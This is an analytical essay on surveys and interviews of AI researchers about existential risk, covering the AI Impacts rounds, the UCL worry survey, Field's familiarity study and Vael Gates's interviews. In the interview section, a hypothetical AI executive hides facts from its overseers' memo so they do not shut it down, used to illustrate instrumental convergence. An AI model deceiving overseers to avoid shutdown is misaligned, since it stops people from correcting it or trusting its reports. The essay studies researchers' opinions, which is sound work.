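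By 2022 researchers also rated Russell's problem, that a machine may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, as more important and harder than they had in 2016. In 2023, 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents were less convinced that AI systems would seek power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. They asked this only in 2023, so the surveys don't show whether that doubt has changed.

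The Asilomar panel doubted in 2009 that an intelligence explosion would happen, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 were already more open to the idea. In all three rounds, a majority gave at least about an even chance to the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Opinion may have shifted between 2009 and 2016, or the panel may never have represented the field.

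In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 70% wanted more priority for safety research. Different random subsets answered the two questions, but the shares add up to 125%, so at least about a quarter of respondents would have agreed with both.

### How the mean can fall while the median stays put

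The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so it is unaffected by how extreme the others are. Suppose nine researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is just under 14%. A year later, the four most worried researchers give lower estimates, and the answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 35%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has fallen to 9%, and three people instead of four now give at least 10%. The real answers changed in much the same way between 2022 and 2023.

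Respondents' preference for round numbers makes the median even less sensitive. In 2023, 58% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Most of the 20% in between probably answered exactly 5%, so the median will stay there until many people change their answers. But in 2022, 48% answered 10% or more, so another two or three percentage points would have raised the median to 10%, and newspapers would have reported that the perceived risk had doubled.

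Something similar happened with the direct questions. In 2023 the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% for extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI. These medians make no sense together as forecasts, since the general outcome includes the more specific one. But the shares of respondents giving at least 10% were close, at 47% and 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. The medians differed because one share was below half and the other above it.

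The fall in the mean from 14% to 9% is weak evidence that researchers became less worried in the year of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, because dropouts from the 2022 survey could explain it. Sampling error can't. The share giving at least 10% fell by ten points, which is more than four standard errors with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. But only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question on outcomes, while nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey did. If the other 179 would all have given less than 10%, the true share in 2022 would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. There is no evidence that the dropouts were so uniformly unworried, and many may just have run out of patience.

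There is also no sign that worry rose. The typical respondent's estimate of the danger did not increase over those fourteen months, even though the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved 13 years closer and Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds.

### Dietterich's refusal and other criticisms

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", although he liked some others. He particularly objected to questions in which respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, because not every AI researcher expects that.

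The assumption that such machines will be built can make a large difference. Someone who sees a 10% chance that anyone will ever build them, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they are built, puts the overall risk at 0.5%, but AI Impacts would record 5%. The objection applies to the question about five outcomes. The direct question about extinction from AI advances contains no such assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

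The mean of the 1,321 answers to that direct question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the researchers with an audience at Harvard. That is almost twice the 9% mean on the question about five outcomes, perhaps partly because respondents had to divide 100% among the five.

AI Impacts has responded to Dietterich's broader complaint that the survey asked so much about extinction. It says half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This only reduces the problem, since the other half saw extinction first. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without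 saying how it would happen, and that such talk drew attention away from more urgent problems.

Grace concedes part of van Erven's point. She says one real weakness of the survey is that nobody knows exactly what respondents mean when they assign a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. Some commented on dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Headlines that report the 5% as a "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate what respondents meant. She still defends asking the question, and told Scientific American that at least one survey should cover whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. This seems right, because the alternative is to rely on the researchers who speak up.

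Other critics distrust the people who run the survey. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and regards advanced AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk. Grace replied that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, in order to reduce bias.

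The organisers' reputation could also affect who responds. AI safety researchers probably take part more often than others, and Grace says a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. One piece of evidence that this matters little comes from 2022, when she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The response rate hardly changed with the logo, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

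Her better evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it, so safety enthusiasts can't be the reason the median is 5%.

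However, this reply strengthens a different criticism. Dietterich doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and people who can't remember thinking about the subject weren't. Many of them may have answered 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Field objects that earlier surveys did not measure how familiar respondents were with AI safety. The question about past thought only partly fills that gap, since someone can think about a subject for years without reading any of the arguments. Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9%. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

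Refusals like Dietterich's could inflate the result too. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link in its emails for people to explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them included among their reasons that they disliked the likely consequences of such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace thinks people who refuse because of their opinions might make up at most around 10% of non-respondents. If they do make up 10%, all of them would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, then the share of all invited researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%. The median would stay at 5% unless considerably more people had refused because of their opinions.

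Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents were disproportionately junior people, who get fewer emails, although seniority made little difference to the answers. She also criticised the choice of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. This criticism is fair, because the survey samples people who build and study AI methods, and researchers who specialise in the social harms of AI might well have answered differently.

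### How much the 5% means

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and their answers to some questions contradict each other. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, concluded that the 2116 date means little except when compared with answers to similarly worded questions in other years. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By 2026 the AI100 panel described mathematics as a field that AI was already transforming.

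Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. Researchers led by Ezra Karger asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Perhaps AI researchers would also have answered very differently if they had seen such examples first.

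AI Impacts gives several good reasons to doubt that 5% means practically zero. Someone who believes that the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would more naturally choose 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can hardly all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. If thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates sharply, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should have given the lowest estimates, but theirs were somewhat higher. These reasons don't show that 5% is accurate, and Grace herself describes the forecasts as rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis.

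The accuracy of the forecasts matters less for the history of attitudes than for policy, because a poor forecast can still accurately reflect what a researcher believes. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These answers contradict both the idea that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously and the idea that most of the field expects doom.

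### Whether the trend could be an illusion

Most of these criticisms concern the level of worry in any one year. If a leading question adds ten points to the share of researchers who want more safety research in every survey, it inflates each year's figure but doesn't affect the change between years. The risk-centred framing, the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, the omission of ethics conferences and the respondents' lack of forecasting skill were all present from the start, so they can't easily explain why support for safety research rose by 19 points.

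The list of venues changed in 2023, after the rise, and the change seems to have made little difference. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues, and the two groups' predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months. Dropouts are not a good explanation for the rise either, because they were common in 2022 but rare in 2023, and support for safety research was almost the same in both years.

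A more serious possibility is that AI Impacts became better known, which changed who answered. Hardly anyone had heard of it in 2016, but its first survey became one of the most discussed papers of 2017. The invitations also linked to earlier rounds. People who cared about AI safety may have been more likely to recognise the 2022 survey and answer it. Grace replies that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in later years, but a moderate change in who took part could have left that median unchanged.

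Suppose that actual support for safety research had stayed at 49% and that supporters and everyone else had been equally likely to answer in 2016. To get 68% in 2022 with an overall response rate of 17%, about 24% of supporters would have had to answer, but only 11% of everyone else. An invitation that mentioned only the future of AI seems unlikely to have produced such a large difference. A smaller difference might account for a few of the 19 points.

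The meaning of "AI safety research" might also have shifted. If researchers associated the term with killer robots in 2016 and with biased hiring software in 2022, more of them could support it without being more worried about catastrophe. AI Impacts partly tested this in 2023 by giving half of the respondents an extra example of safety research, work on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's. Mentioning bias therefore did little to increase support, though the example would not have changed the answers of respondents who already had bias in mind.

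The rise in support for safety research is therefore probably real and probably large. Views could have changed substantially in either direction even though the median held steady. The fall in the mean may be due entirely to respondents who quit the 2022 survey halfway through.

### Since October 2023

Newer surveys have used different questions and respondents, so none of them extends the series. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, and 39% chose a faster one. In November 2026, Sandle reported a majority in favour of slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. An unknown part of the difference comes from the wording rather than a shift towards caution, because a person could want faster progress in AI generally and still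 want companies to stop building the most powerful systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good track records. They answer questions every month, which can track opinion much more closely than surveying new authors every year or so. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by spring 2026 the panel's members expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean they expected a worse impact.

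The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked the panel about catastrophic risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance that AI will be involved in such an event by 2100 and a 15% risk from all causes. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that case, but only about 30% if progress is slow. AI Impacts never asked respondents to separate rapid from slow progress, so its 5% figure may average the answers of researchers who imagined very different speeds.

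## Single surveys that asked different questions

Most other surveys of AI researchers ran only once and used their own wording, so their results can't be added to the AI Impacts trend. They are useful because they cover topics AI Impacts left out, such as what worries researchers most and how well they know the arguments.

### Probabilities from before 2020

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

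Bostrom and the philosopher Müller ran a poll between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

That average depends heavily on who was invited. Two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The group from the conference on the philosophy of AI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18%, and the group from the conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put it at 24%. Members of a Greek professional association for AI put it at 6%, and the world's most cited AI authors put it at 8%. The conference-goers gave 115 of the 170 answers, and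 the other 55 people averaged about 7%.

Dafoe and Russell used the answers of the 29 most-cited authors to argue against Etzioni in 2016. That group's figure of 8% is close to the mean of 9% that Grace and colleagues found in 2023. Twenty-nine answers can't establish much, and the two surveys defined machine intelligence differently. Still, there is no sign that eminent researchers privately put the risk near zero while many of their colleagues were dismissing it. Their willingness to discuss the risk may have later changed more than their estimates of it.

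Müller and Bostrom also met a refusal much like the one Dietterich would give ten years later. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what non-respondents believed, they chose 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their forecast dates, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether non-respondents were less worried.

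Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe the 2019 survey with the unusually low median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. They collected most of the answers in September and October 2019 and the rest in March 2020, after a technical error had left some questions out. The question about outcomes drew 373 responses. Zhang and colleagues consider the results consistent with 2016 because respondents' overall outlook had not changed significantly. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), it went from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019.

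This score is too coarse to show whether fear of catastrophe fell. If respondents moved three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "neutral", the score would rise by only 0.06. A real drop from 5% to 2% could therefore be mistaken for chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate changes in researchers' views from changes in who was in the field. They wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. As a group, these 49 had given machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2062. Three years later they said 2076, though a shift of that size could be chance in so small a group. Newly contacted researchers gave almost the same date as the 2016 sample had. So there is no evidence that, before 2020, researchers were coming to expect advanced AI sooner, either because they changed their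 minds or because new people joined the field.

### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to make computers process human language. A group based mainly at New York University ran the survey in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. The analysis covered 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Nearly three-quarters of them worked in academia.

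One statement in the survey was that it is "plausible" for the "decisions" of AI systems to bring about, before 2100, a disaster on the scale of all-out nuclear war or worse. Thirty-six per cent agreed at least weakly. The survey offered no neutral option, and the percentage excludes people who called the question ill-posed or said they knew too little.

The word "plausible" makes the statement easier to agree with, since people can find an event plausible and still think it very unlikely. But the comparison to nuclear war makes it harder to agree with, and some respondents complained that they would have accepted a less extreme one. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. That conclusion is fair for harm in general, but people who would accept only a milder statement are not worried about existential risk. Other respondents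 objected to the word "decisions", because in their view people make all the choices that lead to an AI system's output.

The statement also covers accidents that have nothing to do with advanced AI. A faulty early-warning program that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles could start a nuclear war without being intelligent or having goals. Respondents could therefore agree with the statement without accepting Russell's or Omohundro's argument.

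Other answers show that the subject had become normal by 2022. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Michael and colleagues also asked people to guess how others in the field would answer. The guesses about AGI were close to the actual results, so researchers knew that their field was divided.

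The sample probably leans towards people who follow such debates, because more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where arguments about AGI were common. It also overrepresents Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the field's professional association.

### Professors and AAAI members, 2023 to 2025

The polls that come closest to covering academics alone are two by Generation Lab, a polling company, with Axios and Syracuse University. The first, Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey*, polled 218 professors of computer science and engineering at 65 leading American departments from 14 July to 6 August 2023. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported that they were split over when or if AI would escape human control, a risk about which the Asilomar panel had wanted to reassure the public in 2009. Loughlin's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization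 Should Govern AI* (2023) reported that a majority wanted a new federal agency or a global organisation to govern AI.

Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey* polled 216 professors on 25–30 October 2023. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports as the main result that 56% called the heads of AI companies somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Several of those executives had signed the extinction statement that May. A professor who thinks they are promoting their products may discount the warning because of who is giving it, without having a view on whether it is true.

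The AAAI surveyed its community for a study of the future of AI research, which ran from summer 2024 until early 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who answered, 67% worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. The 24 researchers in charge of the study included Russell, Etzioni, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, who had taken different sides in the earlier arguments.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought AGI should be under public control if private companies built it. These views are compatible, because people who think current methods will not lead to AGI have little reason to stop using them, but may still not want a company to own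 AGI if they are wrong.

The same survey's answers on ethics and safety need more careful reading, because respondents chose which of the 17 topics to answer questions about. AAAI gives percentages such as 49.38%, 60.62% and 71.88%, which fit a group of 160 almost exactly, so only about a third of the 475 respondents seem to have answered these questions. Two-thirds of this group said ethics and safety were relevant to their own research, but people who work on a topic are the most likely to choose it. The group named misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%) as the most pressing ethical challenges. More than half thought people working on present harms and people working on long-term risks should coordinate better.

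Luye Bao and two colleagues published a survey in October 2025 of 2,352 scientists who publish on AI, with a response rate of 8%. They used a statistical method to sort people into types by the pattern of their answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest type, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21% of the scientists were simply positive. Only 21% of the general public saw both high risks and high benefits. A question that makes people choose between optimism and worry would therefore misdescribe the largest group of scientists.

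### Familiarity with the arguments

Field tested how well his 111 experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. He doesn't date the survey, but one of the texts he gave people to read, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, came out in June 2024, and his paper followed in 2025. A third of the experts had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only its name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

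People can be unfamiliar with a technical term without being negligent or bad at their jobs. Forty-one per cent knew just as little about Markov random fields, a statistical model that standard machine-learning courses cover. Not knowing about the alignment problem is a more serious gap for someone who has an opinion on existential risk, because the main argument starts with that problem.

Experts who knew AI safety terms were less likely to agree with reassuring statements about AI. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

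Part of this link comes from including safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk as part of their work. All of Field's averages for them are multiples of one-seventh, so seven of them probably answered these questions. If so, their average of 1.29 out of 5 on the off-switch statement means that none of them agreed with it. If 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) knew the term "scalable oversight", about four of them agreed with the statement. Without the seven safety researchers, assuming they all knew the term, four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%. The gap narrows from 26 percentage points to 20, which could be chance in groups this small.

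Field also found that opinions clustered. People who saw future AI as a tool tended to think that they could switch it off and that others overstated the danger, while people who saw it as an agent tended to expect drives towards self-preservation and to want researchers to be concerned. This helps explain why the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't persuade some experts, since it describes what a system would do to protect its goals and they don't think the system will have goals.

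Field tested whether reading a good argument reduces scepticism, as it should if ignorance is the main cause. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a piece by Russell on alignment, part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, and their answers moved slightly towards concern, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

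The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to the statement that others overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. With that spread, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but not enough to make up for such small groups. Five minutes of reading evidently doesn't change many minds, though a term's course on the subject might.

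### The University College London survey

The largest survey in this group, and one of the most quoted, comes from a team at University College London (UCL) that studies the social side of technology. The team objects to the AI Impacts survey's questions about the probability of extinction, which it thinks treat researchers as forecasters, hide their uncertainty and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. It asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

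O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. It covered a broader group than AI Impacts did, because it also included scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

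The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. A large sample doesn't correct for a low response rate. A questionnaire about responsibility and society, sent out by a centre for responsible innovation, may appeal to people who already care about AI's social effects, just as a survey by AI Impacts may appeal to people who care about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

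Members of the team read the 3,718 answers to the worry question and assigned each up to three of about 50 codes. The most common worry was malicious use, raised by 10.6% of respondents, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people, fewer than were worried about hype.

"Alignment and control" was a separate code, at 4.0%. One answer in it was about using AI for "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without knowing whether its aims match human interests, which is close to Russell's warning. Three smaller codes may also include people with similar fears: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety worries (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is coming and "we are not ready".

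The team doesn't say how many answers fell under more than one of these five codes. The share of respondents whose greatest worry was in the broad area of advanced AI and its control is therefore between 4.0%, if the largest group included every answer in the smaller ones, and 12.0%, if no answer had more than one of the codes. At 12.0%, it would be larger than the share for malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues grouped malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together, and reported that nearly a quarter of answers concerned how people use AI. But they kept existential risk and alignment as separate categories, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Karanam acknowledges this problem in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She did most of the coding, says that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and notes that the 3% "doesn't tell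 the full story" because more people worried about control or alignment.

The misuse codes could also include catastrophic fears because, as Karanam points out, respondents seldom described the misuse they had in mind. The same code could cover a student cheating in an exam and a terrorist designing a virus. But some respondents plainly rejected existential risk. One who feared malicious use added that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence.

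Even with generous coding, most researchers named something else, which supports the team's main point that extinction does not dominate researchers' worries. The team's further claim, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", is less secure, because 51% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), while those who didn't were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Many respondents apparently expect AI to become far from normal but still worry more about what people will do with the AI that exists now.

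### How 3% and 5% can both be true

The AI Impacts survey asked for a probability, whereas UCL's asked for the top item in a ranking, so UCL's 3% does not refute the AI Impacts median of 5%.

The median probability of catastrophe in one survey and the share of researchers who name existential risk in the other can vary independently. Suppose every researcher answered both surveys honestly and shared the views of Anna Weber, the invented professor who gave catastrophe a 5% chance and ranked misinformation first. The median would be 5%, and nobody would name existential risk. If they all instead put the chance at 0.1% but cared about it more than anything else, everyone would name it.

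Asking respondents for a single worry also makes each worry look less common than it is. When AAAI's respondents could pick several ethical challenges, 75% picked misinformation, but only 8.8% of UCL's respondents named it when they were limited to one worry. The two groups differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. It would be wrong to conclude from UCL's survey that 91% of AI researchers don't care about misinformation, or that 97% don't care about existential risk.

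This removes the contradiction, but the combined results are still odd. In 2023, 38% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the same was true of UCL's respondents, and all of the 3.4% who named existential risk were in this group, then about nine in ten of the people who saw at least a 10% chance of something like extinction were more worried about something else. If the wider 12% is the right figure, the share is still about two in three. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so it is hard to justify ranking that risk below fake news.

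Part of the gap may arise because the AI Impacts question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and uses the vague phrase "extremely bad". People also worry more about what they can see, so a researcher who comes across fabricated videos every week may feel more strongly about them than about an event in 2060, regardless of the expected harm. And some respondents may have given their probabilities little thought. A person who has never thought about extinction can type "5" when a form asks for a number, but won't bring it up unprompted.

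The last two explanations probably account for much of this, because the AI Impacts survey found the same 5% probability among people who had hardly thought about the subject. The probability therefore seems to be something most academics concede when asked. That is a real change from calling the idea science fiction, but it gives them little reason to act differently.

### Results that predate 2025 and 2026

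| Survey | Fieldwork | Responses | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 – May 2013 | 170 | Probability of existential catastrophe if machines can do most jobs | Mean 18%; 8% among the most cited |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept – Oct 2019, March 2020 | 373 | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues | May – June 2022 | 327 | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% agree |
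| Generation Lab | July – Aug 2023 | 218 | When or if AI will escape human control | Split |
| Generation Lab | Oct 2023 | 216 | Sincerity of company heads who call for regulation | 56% call them disingenuous |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June – July 2024 | 3,718 | Greatest single worry | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and early 2025 | 475 | Pausing research until safety mechanisms exist | 70% opposed |
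| Field | After June 2024 | 111 | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agree |
| Bao and colleagues | Published Oct 2025 | 2,352 | Risks and benefits together | 41% see both as high |

The surveys in the first six rows were finished before 2025, and AAAI's was finished by March 2025. None of the nine can reflect progress made in 2026. Even the UCL survey, published in March 2026, describes what researchers thought in the summer of 2024.

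Some answers will have become outdated faster than others. The 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI were judging the technology, as were the UCL respondents who worried most about hype. By late 2026 the AI100 panel was calling general-purpose AI an everyday reality, so a new survey might well find fewer people in both groups. Worries about crime, jobs and misinformation don't depend on AI being overrated, and more capable systems could make them stronger. Progress since 2024 could therefore have made researchers more worried about everything and still left existential risk in sixteenth place.

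Newer figures come from different questions or, like those of the LEAP panel, from different kinds of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject, using a version of the AI Impacts extinction question that researchers had answered more than two years earlier. Before the event began, the attendees' average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the estimate was probably higher mainly because people who attend such an event are already worried about existential risk.

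## Interviews that put the arguments to researchers

A survey respondent who says AI poses little risk may have rejected the arguments or never heard them. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, avoided this ambiguity by explaining the arguments to 97 AI researchers individually and asking each what they thought. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

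### Who agreed to talk

According to *Interviews*, the web page that presents the project, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. AI Impacts drew on the same two conferences for its first surveys. The other five interviewees came from recommendations, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes them as generally more senior and as having thought about alignment an unusual amount.

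Sixty-six of the 97 interviewees worked in academia, 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. The largest group was the 38 PhD students, and only 15 interviewees were assistant, associate or full professors. The median age was about 30. The interviews are therefore better evidence about young academics than about senior ones.

Gates emailed strangers and paid those who took part. The email described the study as being about how researchers saw AI and the future of the field. It did not mention safety, so people who worried about AI had no special reason to reply. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, and thought those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. Such people may also be quicker to accept a point when someone explains it to them.

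### The AI chief executive and its memo

Each call lasted 40 to 60 minutes. *Interview with cvgig*, the transcript of a call with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, shows how Gates used the script. The call began with the interviewee's own work, the benefits and risks of AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more.

Gates then gave a short speech, saying that deep learning had taken off in 2012 and that ten years later GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could write text, translate and do some programming. If AI kept attracting money and talent and hardware kept improving, Gates said, AI might become very general, or it might hit a ceiling. Gates asked whether there would ever be systems with the cognitive abilities to replace all current jobs, and if so, when.

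Next, Gates asked the neuroscientist to imagine such a system as the chief executive of a company. The company's owner tells the system to maximise profits without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates then asked for a reaction to the alignment problem, stated as the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous.

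In the last part of the story, people have to approve the AI's big plans based on a one-page memo. The AI learns that they shut it down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. This is an example of instrumental convergence, which Gates called "instrumental incentives". Gates again asked the interviewee what they thought of the argument.

The script was not neutral, since Gates gave several reasons to expect progress before asking about dates and mentioned the possible ceiling only briefly. Both questions about the arguments also paired a prediction with a claim that the outcome would be dangerous, so someone who accepted only the prediction could not answer simply. Gates belonged to the AI alignment community, but the neuroscientist learned this only at the end, after asking what the interview was for.

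Gates thinks the interviewer matters a great deal, and compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are to changing their beliefs. Gates's friendliness, knowledge of the arguments and post at Stanford probably helped. Because Gates was the only interviewer, nobody can tell how much of the agreement depended on who was asking.

### Valid and invalid in the same hour

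Once the calls were over, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled the common answers in the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed analysed them, as Gates's team explained in *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. Many interviewees gave more than one answer to the same question:

| | Gave some answer | Yes at some point | No at some point | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI ever exist? | 96 | 73 | 30 | 9 |
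| Is the alignment argument valid? | 95 | 55 | 58 | At least 18 |
| Is the argument from instrumental convergence valid? | 91 | 55 | 51 | At least 15 |

The minimums in the last column follow from the other figures. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 40 never called it valid. Since 58 called it invalid, at least 18 of them must also have called it valid.

Shermohammed counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 58% of those who responded accepted the alignment argument. Excluding anyone who also called it invalid lowers the share to at most 39%, so whether a majority agreed depends on the rule used. Among the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, only 44% called both valid at some point.

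A tick-box survey would have forced these people to choose one answer. Some were thinking aloud about a question they had never considered, and others probably accepted one half of it and rejected the other. The labelling adds uncertainty too. Huang assigned most of the labels and could see each person's other answers, while Gates made only occasional corrections and didn't check every label. But 83 of the interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so anyone who distrusts the labels can redo most of them.

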